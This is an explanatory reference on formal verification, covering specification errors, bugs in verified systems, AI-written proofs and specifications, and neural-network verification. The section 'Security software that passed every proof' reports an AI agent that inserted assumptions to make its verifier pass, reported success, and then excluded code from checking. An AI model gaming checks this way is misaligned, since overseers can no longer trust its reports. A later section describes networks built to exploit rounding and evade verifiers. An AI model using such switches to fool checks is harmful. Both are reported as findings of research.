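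However, a checker can test only correctness, and a shorter proof is not always clearer. The edition that Sernau's team wrote for readers is about four times as long as the compact edition, but a kernel checks both editions only for correctness. It also can't check explanations in English, so if a sentence in one of the long expositions misdescribes the step it explains, the Lean code will still compile, and only a reader who knows the mathematics can notice the error.

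## How specifications of ordinary software go wrong

People could confirm that Alpöge's Lean theorem was the Riemann hypothesis because the statement is short and mathematicians had agreed on its meaning for more than a century. Ordinary software rarely comes with such a statement. Somebody has to work out what the program should do and write it in formal logic, and if they make a mistake, even a valid proof will guarantee the wrong behavior.

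### Four failures

The specification of a program usually has two parts. The precondition P(x) says which inputs x are permitted, and the postcondition Q(x, y) says which outputs y are acceptable for x. A program C meets the specification when, for every x,

if P(x), then Q(x, C(x)).

A specification can describe the wrong behavior. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. Some people would expect 1, 2, 3, 4, while others would want every repeated number removed, leaving 1, 3, 4. A formal specification can encode only one of these meanings. If it encodes the second when the user intended the first, a program proved to meet it will still delete data the user wanted to keep.

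A specification can also say too little. Suppose a program for sorting numbers only has to produce output in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list passes, because an empty list has no two items out of order. It still passes if every output value must also occur in the input. Requiring every input value to occur in the output rules out the empty list, but a program could still turn 2, 1, 2 into 1, 2. The missing condition is that each value must occur equally often in both lists:

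for every value v, count(v, output) = count(v, input).

Together with ascending order, this leaves exactly one acceptable output for each input.

Experts make this mistake too. Lahiri describes a specification GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the items common to two lists. It required every item in the result to occur in both lists, and no item to appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", although a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The correction is to require an item to be in the result if *and only if* it occurs in both lists.

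Some specifications can be met trivially, so proving that a program meets them doesn't show that it works correctly. If the precondition is never true, the formula above holds whatever C does. Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a specification like this in *Beyond Type-checking*. Its postcondition accepted every correct output in their tests and rejected every incorrect one, but its precondition accepted none of the inputs the program had to handle. A scoring system that checked only the postcondition would have given it a full score. The example shows that such scoring can miss this flaw, but it doesn't show how often models write such specifications.

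The remaining failure is to omit some part of the world that matters. Suppose engineers prove that a traffic-light controller never shows green in two crossing directions at once. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) recalls a tractor that was only halfway across a junction when the cross-traffic got a green light. The controller at that junction could have met the same specification, which covers the lights but not slow vehicles.

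### The model between the program and the world

Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher, wrote his paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war. On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack because the rising moon was reflecting its radar signals. The people who assessed the threat decided against a counter-attack. A massive attack seemed very unlikely because the system was new, international tension was fairly low and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

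Nobody had proved the warning system correct, but Smith thought a proof would not have prevented the false alarm. Designers build a program around a model of its surroundings, and every model has to leave things out to be usable. But the program acts in the real world, including the parts its designers left out. A proof relates the program to the model. Smith argued that logicians have a precise theory of that relation, but nobody has a comparable theory of how the model relates to the world. A proof for Thule might have established that the system raised the alarm whenever echoes matched a certain pattern, and echoes from the rising moon could still have matched it.

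Designers can add the moon to the model once they have thought of it, but a proof cannot show whether they have thought of everything. Smith's other examples show how varied the omissions can be. In one, each machine may have done exactly what its designers specified. An operator had loaded a training tape with a simulated Soviet attack onto a spare computer, which automatically took over when the main machine failed.

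Smith also described how an aim can narrow on its way to a programmer. The public wants peace, and the president takes this to mean a strong defence. Several steps later, a technician has to write a program that responds to the difference between two and four volts on a wire. A proof about the voltages may be easy, but people care that missiles launch only if an attack is real, which is much harder to prove. Leaving the human operators out of the specification makes the proof easier still, but human judgement prevented the disaster at Thule.

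Smith thought verification could reach programs of several hundred lines, but the seL4 kernel, which has since been verified, is far longer. His argument about models doesn't depend on program length, however, so verifying larger programs doesn't refute it.

### Fetzer's objection and the replies to it

Three years later the philosopher James Fetzer questioned a different link, the one between a program and the machine that runs it. In *Program verification* (1988), he argued that deduction can prove things about algorithms, which are logical structures, but cannot verify programs, which are causal models of those structures. In his view, a completely reliable and generally applicable way to guarantee how programs perform was "not even a theoretical possibility".

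A proof about a program relies on rules for what its instructions do, such as a rule that a particular instruction adds 1 to a register. This rule is true by definition for an abstract machine, but for a physical chip it is a factual claim that a manufacturing fault or overheating could make false, so deduction alone cannot establish it.

A hostile letter to the journal, printed under the heading *Editorial Process Verification*, argued that Fetzer had misrepresented the goal of verification as an absolute guarantee. The seL4 theorem supports this objection because it explicitly assumes that the hardware behaves as the model describes.

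In *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Peter Ladkin (2019) refutes the claim that verifying a physical program is always impossible. Verifying a program means comparing it with some specification. If the specification is logically equivalent to "true", a one-step proof shows that any program meets it, including one running on real hardware. But the refutation works only because this specification is trivial to meet. Once a specification requires something that a broken chip could prevent, the proof needs a premise about the chip, as Fetzer said.

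Fetzer wrote in a later online exchange that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics. Read that way, his position is hard to dispute and much less damaging to verification, since engineers who calculate the load on a bridge also depend on measurements of steel. Every program that runs on a processor depends on the same premises about it, so many people have a chance to notice if those premises are false. A specification may belong to a single program and have only a handful of readers, so Smith's problem is usually more serious in practice.

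### Where the bugs were in verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs. Each system stores copies of data on several servers. The servers follow a protocol (rules for exchanging messages) to keep the copies consistent when machines crash or messages arrive late. The researchers read the code and specifications, tested the programs under simulated network and disk failures, and found 16 bugs.

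| System | Specification | Verification tools | Shim layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Verdi | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Chapar | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The shim layer is the unproved code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. None of the bugs was in the protocols, although the researchers spent more than eight months looking specifically for bugs there. Mature systems without proofs have many protocol bugs, so the proofs seem to have worked where they applied.

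IronFleet's specification did not require servers to handle duplicate requests correctly. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, and a server that receives the same request to add 1 to a counter twice should add 1 only once. IronFleet did this, but when Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch off duplicate detection, the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and that, as they understood it, the consistency property they set out to prove did not cover duplicates. They added a comment to the code to make this clear. Whether this was a bug depends on what users expected, and users would have had to read the specification closely to notice the omission. Fonseca and colleagues admit that it was not obvious to them at first.

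An example program in Chapar contained a check that could never fail. In the program, one user uploads a photo and then a post announcing it, and another user who can see the post should also be able to see the photo. The check should have tested that the photo was there. Instead, it tested that the post was not empty, and it ran only if the post contained the word "Uploaded".

The eleven shim-layer bugs came from false assumptions about what lay outside the verified code. Verdi's programmers assumed that one read from the network would return a client's whole request, so a request that arrived in pieces crashed the server. Their code also discarded the old saved copy of the data before the new one was on disk, so a crash between those steps lost the data. If a temporary error stopped the server from opening the saved copy, the server acted as though no copy existed and gave clients answers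 that ignored earlier operations.

One crash happened in code that Rocq had generated from verified source. A function in that code called itself once for every request that a recovering server had missed, and after more than 500,000 missed requests it ran out of stack memory. The proof covered what the function computed but not how much memory it needed.

The study covers only three research prototypes and focuses on source code and specifications, so it may have undercounted faults elsewhere, such as in the operating system. But the specifications, tools and shim layers where it found bugs typically amounted to only a few hundred lines of source code, so people checking a verified system can start there.

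AI-written programs have since shown a similar pattern. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved it correct in Lean. One of its main theorems guarantees that compressing and then decompressing any data of less than a gigabyte returns the original. This theorem is too weak on its own, since two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it, but other proofs cover the compression method. The theorem also applies only to data that lean-zip itself compressed, whereas an attacker can send any file.

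*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post from April 2026, describes how its author removed the theorems from lean-zip and gave the code to a Claude agent to attack. The agent used fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of altered inputs and watch for crashes. After more than 105 million runs, the agent had found no memory faults in lean-zip's own code, but it had found two bugs that the proofs did not cover.

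One bug was in the archive reader, for which nobody had written any theorems. The reader accepted the size recorded in the archive's directory without comparing it with the file's real size. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes made the program request that much memory and crash. The blog post attributes this bug to a missing specification.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the code that compiled Lean programs need to run. Lean-zip's proofs assumed that the runtime worked. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + *n* bytes of memory, but the sum wrapped around to zero at 2⁶⁴, so for *n* = 2⁶⁴ − 1 it came out as 23. The program could then read a much longer file into a 23-byte space and overwrite the memory beyond it. Every version of Lean 4 up to that time had the bug.

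### Security software that passed every proof

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports on security software that AI agents wrote in SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada with an automatic verifier. The verifier proved all 49,280 conditions it generated, but the software still contained serious defects.

One mistake was in FrodoKEM, a method of agreeing on secret keys that is designed to withstand quantum computers. The agent's encoder always packed two bits of the message into each coefficient, which is right only for the smallest of FrodoKEM's several sizes. The standard's published test values for the larger sizes exposed the error. Philipp calls this a correct proof of a wrong specification. By his own account, however, the proofs for FrodoKEM covered only run-time errors, such as reading outside an array. The specification was therefore also incomplete, because it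 didn't define what the encoder should produce.

The agent also wrote a version of SSH, a protocol for secure remote connections. SSH derives its session keys by combining four values in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of them. The code still passed verification because nobody had specified the order. When the client connected to OpenSSH, a separately written program, the opening exchange succeeded because it did not use the derived keys, but the first encrypted packet failed. Testing the client only against a server with the same swap would have missed the error.

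The agent also weakened the checks on its own work. When it could not prove some conditions in an early program, it inserted statements that made the verifier assume them, then reported success. A person noticed, and Philipp banned the practice. The agent later excluded many pieces of code from verification. He could not ban that outright, because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, has to stay outside the proof.

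Verifying FrodoKEM took about six hours of human supervision, compared with roughly six weeks for a junior developer doing comparable work. This is only one comparison, but if it is typical, checking the specification against the standard will take up a growing share of the human effort.

### A theorem that was easier than intended

Mathematicians can also prove a statement and find that they wanted a stronger one. In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof for problem 124 on a public list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem starts with several different whole numbers, all at least 3, for which

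1/(d₁ − 1) + 1/(d₂ − 1) + … ≥ 1.

The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large number is a sum of powers of these numbers, with each power of each number used at most once.

Aristotle proved a version that allows the zeroth power, so each starting number also contributes a 1. This makes the proof short. All the powers go in one list, in ascending order. Sums of items from the list reach every positive whole number if no item exceeds the sum of all earlier items by more than 1. For any item N and any starting number *d*, the powers of *d* below N add up to at least (N − 1)/(d − 1). Adding these amounts for all the starting numbers gives at least N − 1, so N exceeds the sum of all earlier items by at most 1.

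A harder version, which Erdős and three co-authors published in 1996, leaves out the ones. The list for 3, 4 and 7 then begins with 3, so the argument fails at its first step. Aristotle's proof was correct but did not cover this version. Erdős had omitted the restriction when he restated the problem elsewhere, so a reader could have confirmed that the Lean statement matched his words and still missed the difference. To notice it, someone had to know what made the original question hard.

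### Specifications written by AI systems

If AI systems can write code and proofs, the obvious next step is to have them write the specifications. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 500 real problems that users had reported in Python software, each with a known correct fix. An automated pipeline first produced a formal specification for every problem. In one problem, the graph-drawing library matplotlib cut off part of a histogram because it calculated the frame from a simplified set of points. The specification requires every point to lie inside the frame and each side of the frame to touch at least one point. Without the second requirement, an enormous frame with a tiny graph in it would pass.

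The pipeline kept a specification only if the corrected program met it and the original faulty program did not. Verification usually also had to fail after small deliberate changes to the corrected program. AI auditors then searched for incorrect programs that met the specification and correct programs that did not.

Claude Opus 4.8 solved 85.0% of the problems without a specification and 95.1% when the researchers supplied the correct one, which eliminated about two-thirds of the failures. Having the model write its own specification and verify its code against it did not help. Most of the faulty specifications constrained only part of the required behaviour.

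The gain from a correct specification may not come entirely from verification. The pipeline had access to the correct fix and the hidden tests when it wrote the specifications, so the specifications answered questions that the original reports left open, though the researchers checked that they revealed nothing about the fix itself. About a quarter of the fixes that passed every hidden test still failed on some other input, so the tests alone were not enough.

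Ma and colleagues report that 56% of the model's own specifications passed their audit, but also that the audit rejected 51% of the specifications from solved problems and 92% of those from unsolved ones. These figures cannot describe the same set of specifications, because an overall rejection rate of 44% is lower than the rate in either group. Either way, the audit rejected a large share of them.

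An audit by AI systems can itself be wrong. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) instead judges specifications by running them. AI models write the specifications for Verus, a verifier for programs in the language Rust. A specification is normally a logical statement that a computer cannot execute, so the researchers extended a Verus tool to turn it into a program that returns yes or no. They then run that program on valid and invalid inputs, and on correct and incorrect outputs. A faithful specification accepts the valid inputs and correct outputs and rejects the others.

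They illustrate the method with a program that searches a sorted list for a value and returns its first position, counting from 0, or −1 if the value is missing. Each of these four specifications fails a different kind of test:

| What the faulty specification requires | How a test exposes it |
|---|---|
| Every value in the list is larger than the one before | It rejects the valid list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 |
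| The list has the stated length | It accepts the unsorted list 3, 2, 3 |
| The answer is a position where the value occurs | It rejects the correct answer, −1, for a missing value |
| The answer is any position of the value, or −1 if it is missing | It accepts position 3 for the value 20, which first occurs at position 1 |

The real test set contains 581 harder problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. Its tests include "hacks", inputs that contestants devised to break one another's programs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems. The other frontier models did so for 51.1% to 57.8%, and often failed on problems for which they could write a correct program. When a language model judged the specifications instead, it missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught. The tests may still overstate the models' success,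 because success rates kept falling as the researchers added more tests.

*AuxSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to Lean, where many postconditions cannot be run directly. It pairs a postcondition that describes the correct outputs with a second one that a computer can evaluate. It runs the second on fixed examples and uses language models to look for further faults. A separate proof can show that the two postconditions agree on every valid input. Wang, Yuan and colleagues used the test results to train a 27-billion-parameter model. At least one of the model's four attempts was acceptable on 14.3% of the test problems before training and on 84.3% after, a better result than that of any frontier model they tried.

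A specification rated "acceptable" here may still not be faithful. The researchers used the same kinds of checks to build a collection of 3,037 problems with specifications, then tried to prove that each pair of postconditions agreed. This exposed faults in 31 problems that had passed the tests and the language-model judges. Experts reviewed 300 of the problems in full and found errors in 21, and a later attempt to prove the programs correct exposed one more. In nine cases both postconditions contained the same misunderstanding, so proving that they agreed could not reveal it.

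### How well people can check a specification

Defenders of verification reply that a specification is usually much shorter than the code, and that people can review it, test it and prove it consistent. Each of these checks helps with some failures more than others.

Specifications vary greatly in length. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in a few lines, but seL4's abstract specification is more than half as long as its C code. Short specifications can also hide mistakes, as the reviewers of GPT-4's two-line specification discovered.

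Reviewing works better when people see concrete consequences. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a tool that looks for examples on which possible programs give different answers and asks the user which answer is right. It might ask whether the common elements of [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] are [2, 2]. In a small study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder, up from 40% without it.

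Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, translate code into precise English and point users to the lines most likely to differ from what they wanted. The researchers first studied bugs that a reader could recognise from such a description. Incomplete requests caused between 43.6% and 46.7% of these bugs, for example when a program returned a default value but the user had expected an error message. Users often don't realise they have a preference until they see a program violate it.

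Testing is a good way to catch specifications that say too little or can be met trivially. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that disables parts of a program and checks whether the rest still passes verification, which would reveal a gap like IronFleet's. A single test can also do more for a specification than for a program. If the empty list exposes a missing condition in a sorting specification, adding that condition and proving that the program meets it protects every input. But if the test's author misread the requirement, a specification with the same misreading will pass. The Codeforces hacks and OpenSSH were useful because other people had written them.

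Proving that a specification is consistent catches only some mistakes. If a postcondition contradicts itself, no program can meet it for a permitted input, so any attempt to prove a program correct will fail and somebody will notice. A contradiction in the precondition or the assumed axioms is more dangerous, because every program can then be proved correct. A consistency check can catch this, but a consistent specification may still describe the wrong behavior. It is more useful to prove that the specification has a property people care about, as the seL4 team did for integrity and confidentiality.

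A specification's omissions about the world are the hardest failures to catch, because a review or test based on the specification is likely to share them. The clearest successes came from running the finished system against something its developers did not control, such as a faulty network or another company's software. After their study, Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests aimed at the boundary between proved and unproved code, and it detected 13 of the 16 bugs. Such testing is practical when the system depends on a network or a disk, because engineers know most of the ways these fail. But an early-warning system has to distinguish missiles from everything else that might appear on a radar screen, and its designers cannot test it against a real attack.

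## Proofs about trained neural networks, and what understanding contributes to them

Nobody can write a full specification for most tasks that neural networks do. If an engineer could define in formal logic which arrangements of pixels show a stop sign, she could program that definition directly and wouldn't need to train a network. Researchers therefore prove narrower properties that don't require a definition of a stop sign.

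The most common one is local robustness. Let x be an input, which is a list of numbers such as the brightness values of an image, and let f(x) be the label the network gives it. The network is locally robust at x with radius ε if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ such that |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

In words, every input within distance ε of x gets the same label as x, where distance is the largest change in any single number in the input. Researchers began to worry about whether classifiers had this property in 2013, when they found that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier give a completely different answer.

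Testing can't establish robustness because there are too many nearby images to check. A 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 3,072 colour values, each with 256 possible levels. If each value can stay the same or move up or down by one level, there are up to 3^3,072 nearby images, a number with 1,466 digits.

Robustness is also a weak specification, since a network that gives every image the same label satisfies it. If a network mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, a robustness proof guarantees only that it gives nearby images the same wrong label.

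### Interval bounds and case splitting

Many networks consist of units that compute a weighted sum of their inputs and then apply relu, where relu(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. A verifier, a program that tries to prove properties of a network, can work out the lowest and highest value each unit could have. For example, if a lies between 0 and 1 and b between 1 and 2, then 2a − 3b lies between −6 and −1, so relu(2a − 3b) is always 0. The verifier continues layer by layer until it has limits on the final scores. If the score for the original label always stays above the others, the network is robust at that input.

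These interval bounds take little compute and always contain the true range, but they can be far too wide. For example, suppose a network computes relu(x) + relu(−x) for x between −1 and 1. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so the interval bounds for the sum are 0 and 2. The true range is 0 to 1, because the two units are never active together. The interval method gives the wider range because it does not track that both units depend on the same x.

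A verifier can recover the true range by splitting the problem into cases. If x is at least 0, the sum is x + 0, which is at most 1. If x is at most 0, the sum is 0 − x, which is also at most 1. But the number of cases can double with every split. Suppose there are 50 inputs, each with its own pair of units, and the network adds up the outputs of all the units. The interval bound is now 100 and the true maximum is 50. A program that splits on the sign of every input has to examine 2⁵⁰ cases, more than a quadrillion. A person who notices that relu(x) + relu(−x) is the absolute value of x can see at once that each pair contributes at most 1.

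Better verifiers capture some of these relations automatically. Between −1 and 1, relu(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and relu(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding the two limits cancels x and gives an upper limit of exactly 1 for the sum, without splitting. But for relu(x) − relu(2x)/2, which is always 0, the best upper limit from straight lines of this kind is 1/2. Either splitting at x = 0 or noticing that relu(2x) is twice relu(x) is enough to prove that it is 0.

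### Why exact verification is hard

Choosing cases cleverly is unlikely to remove the difficulty entirely. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that deciding whether a ReLU network has a given property is NP-complete. Nobody knows a method for any NP-complete problem that avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case, and most computer scientists think none exists.

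Turning a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network shows this. Each clause in the puzzle is something like "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the unit relu(c − a − b) equals 1 when that clause is false and 0 when it is true. Adding up one such unit per clause counts the false clauses. The inputs could also take values between 0 and 1, so the network needs a second output that is zero only when every input is exactly 0 or 1. The sum of relu(x) − relu(2x − 1) over all inputs x is such an output. A verifier that can always determine whether both outputs can be zero together can solve every 3-SAT puzzle.

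*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 test networks that encode such puzzles, with up to 100 variables each. Four verifiers solved all of them. The hardness result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't rule out success on many particular networks.

Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' verifier, avoids many splits by splitting a relu into cases only when it has to. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that it treats the input and output of each relu as separate quantities, allows them to be temporarily inconsistent, and corrects the inconsistencies as it goes. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a prototype system of 45 small networks that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. These networks were about ten times larger than the largest ones earlier methods could handle.

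Some of the original ACAS Xu checks took days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three verifiers each decided all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. In 47 of the problems, the network did not have the required property.

### What verifiers could prove in 2026

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that 8 teams competed on 25 sets of problems. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets. The organisers run every tool on rented computers that cost the same. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

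The overall winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines straight-line limits with case splitting on a graphics processor. It decided 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. The table shows its results on six of the sets.

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Time limit per problem | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ten rules about turn advice | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
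| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same class throughout a region | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Robustness | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Robustness, from one pixel to the whole image | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Robustness with ε = 1/255 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
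| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Robustness | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved every property of VGG16 but left more than a third of the transformer problems undecided, although VGG16 is over a thousand times larger. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, contain more complicated operations than relu. The transformer problems also exclude any that a simple verifier could already prove. Even so, the transformers were kept shallow and narrow to make verification more feasible, and they classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

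Training a network to be easy to verify usually makes it less accurate. One set of verification problems uses image classifiers trained this way on CIFAR-10, a dataset of images in ten categories. With ε = 2/255, one of these networks labels 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that the correct label is robust for 66.0% of all test images. With ε = 8/255, the corresponding network's figures are only 57.2% and 35.5%.

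The property proved about a sentence classifier can be far from the one people want. One of these classifiers is meant to recognise when a user asks whether she is talking to a robot. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a tiny network then classifies the list. To state the property, researchers generated rewordings of a sentence and drew the smallest box containing all of their lists. A proof covers every point in the box, including points that correspond to no sentence. It does not cover the language model that produced the numbers, or any rewording whose list falls outside the box.

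Another approach uses a second network to describe the world. In one set of problems, an image generator takes a distance as input and draws the car ahead, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier has to show that the estimate stays close to the input distance. α,β-CROWN proved this in 8 of 21 cases and found counterexamples in 12. Each proof covers every image the generator can draw from the stated inputs. It does not establish whether those images resemble real roads, which is the question about models that Brian Cantwell Smith raised in 1985.

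### Verdicts without proofs

Most of these tools output a verdict without a proof that a small independent program could check. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong, including counterexamples that failed when checked. Agate, an unfinished tool with a last-minute bug, gave 955 such answers. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94, and even α,β-CROWN gave one.

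The tool in second place, Vibecheck, had none. Its developers produced it in two months with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", a term for software that people create by prompting an AI system, often without reading much of the code. A clean record in the competition is weaker evidence of correctness than a proof accepted by Lean's kernel, because if a verifier wrongly claims that a property holds, the organisers find out only if another tool produces a counterexample or they hid one themselves.

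The transformer problems illustrate the risk. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200, and α,β-CROWN for 123. The problem set leaves out nearly every case with a known counterexample, so a program that always answered "proved" would also have scored 200. ACT may have a better method, but this result doesn't show it, and ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is to require tools to supply proofs, which would bring the field closer to the de Bruijn criterion.

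### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Even a correct proof may not apply to the network as a computer runs it. Many verifiers treat a network as a formula over real numbers, but computers round most results to a fixed number of digits. With real numbers, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 and (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 both equal 1. In the common 32-bit format, the second is still 1, but the first is 0 because adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000 again.

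A malicious designer can use this as a switch. Suppose one unit adds these three numbers, and the network behaves well when the result is 1 and badly when it is 0. A verifier that models the sum in real numbers finds only the good behaviour, even though a processor that adds the numbers in the wrong order produces the bad behaviour.

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed how to efficiently find inputs on which rounding errors make a network violate properties that two verifiers claimed to have proved. Careful developers responded by ensuring that rounding inside the verifier never makes its computed bounds too narrow. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue that this protects the proof only for a network computed with exact real numbers. The network on the user's device makes its own rounding errors, which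 may vary between runs if the hardware changes the order of additions. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order and precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable. They also argue that verifying the deployed network, including its rounding errors, would take much more computation.

An ordinary trained network is unlikely to contain such a switch by accident, though rounding can still change a label when two scores are almost equal. The attack matters most when the recipient doesn't trust whoever supplied the network, which is the situation proof-carrying code was designed for. Necula and Lee's recipients had an axiom about how machine numbers wrap around. A verifier for networks needs equally exact rules for the arithmetic of the device that will run them.

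The competition also had to account for rounding. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small margin, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. In 2026 a counterexample had to meet the input requirements exactly. If its output missed the specification by up to 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the organisers did not mark another tool's proof as wrong because of it. Ladner and colleagues admit that borderline cases still depend on the software that runs the network.

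### Compact proofs

Local robustness concerns only the inputs close to a given input. To prove how well a network performs over all its inputs without trying each one, a verifier needs some knowledge of how the network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured how much that knowledge helps.

The experiment used 151 small transformers, each trained to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks differed only in their random starting weights. Each had a single layer, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. There are 64⁴ possible inputs (about 17 million), few enough to try them all and compare the result with shorter proofs.

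The team first worked out how one network does the task. A transformer assigns each number in the list a share of its attention and then mixes information from the numbers in those proportions. In these networks, raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention, relative to the other numbers, by about 3.4. For the list 10, 20, 15, 18, the number 20 therefore gets about 92% of the attention and 18 gets most of the rest. The network then copies what it attends to into its answer. The order of the numbers has little effect on the answer, and so does a direct path that carries the last number to the output without going through attention. Measurements on the other 150 networks matched this explanation.

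Each proof by Gross and colleagues has a general argument and a calculation. The argument shows that, for any weights, the calculation gives a number no higher than the network's true accuracy. They then run the calculation on the weights of a particular network. The proof for a sorting network has the same two parts, with the 0-1 principle as the argument and the sixteen checks as the calculation. Because the calculation makes up almost all of each proof, Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

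The paper compares 102 proof strategies. The brute-force strategy runs the network on every input and requires no understanding of how the network works. The cubic strategy checks only lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. To cover the list 5, 9, 30, 12, it checks simpler lists such as 5, 5, 30, 12 and 9, 9, 30, 12. Because attention forms a weighted average, a network that is right on all the relevant simple lists must also be right on the original. The other 100 strategies, called subcubic, avoid going through every combination of three numbers. They calculate separate bounds on the effects of different parts of the network, or replace a large table of attention scores with a much simpler one.

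| Strategy | Operations (approximate) | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1.1 billion |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Subcubic | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Subcubic, without the "mean+diff" trick | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |
| Subcubic, with simplified attention and direct path | 2 million | 61.0% | 8,000 |
| The same, with a cruder limit on the simplification error | 4 million | 0.0003% | 8,000 |

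The last column shows Gross and colleagues' measure of how much a strategy leaves unexplained. The measure is how many numbers are still needed to describe the network's behaviour fully if the strategy's assumptions about the network's structure are right. Brute force involves no such assumptions, so it needs 64 output scores for each of 17 million inputs, or about 1.1 billion numbers.

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than the brute-force proof, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The subcubic proofs are about ten times shorter still, but the best of them in the table guarantees only 70.2% accuracy. The networks are just as accurate, and the other 30 points or so come from cases in which the proof can't rule out a mistake.

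The mean+diff trick uses a little knowledge of a network to tighten a guarantee about it. Suppose part A of a network contributes y and part B contributes z − y, where y lies between 0 and 10 and z between −1 and 1. The total is z, so it never falls below −1. A proof that limits the parts separately finds a minimum of 0 for A and −11 for B, so its limit for the total is −11. It ignores that both parts depend on y, which is the same mistake as treating relu(x) and relu(−x) as unrelated. The trick moves B's average over z, which is −y, into A, so that A contributes 0 and B contributes z. The separate minimums are now 0 and −1, which add up to the exact limit. To know where the trick will help, someone has to know which quantities vary a lot and which hardly vary.

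Gross and colleagues also tested whether a more accurate explanation gives a tighter guarantee. Some subcubic strategies assume that attention depends only on the size of the number attended to, which is closer to true for some of the 151 networks than for others. Guarantees were generally tighter for networks that fit the assumption better, even among proofs of the same length. The clearest of these trends explained only about 41% of the variation between networks.

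These results make understanding measurable in a way that fits the ability view from the start of this reference. An explanation that leaves out something important leads to a long proof or a poor guarantee, however persuasive it sounds. But the experiment also shows that proof doesn't require understanding when the task is small, since checking every input by brute force gave the best guarantee. Understanding becomes necessary when there are too many inputs to try. For example, GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token inputs.

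Later researchers have used compact proofs mainly to test explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents them as a way to judge any explanation of a network's mechanism, because the same procedure scores both the explanation's accuracy and its simplicity. One follow-up study it cites, by Wilson Wu and colleagues (2024), examined small networks that learn to combine rearrangements of five objects. The proofs exposed a gap in other researchers' published explanations of such networks, which gave no useful guarantee. A more complete explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, but the calculation was only about three times faster than brute force.

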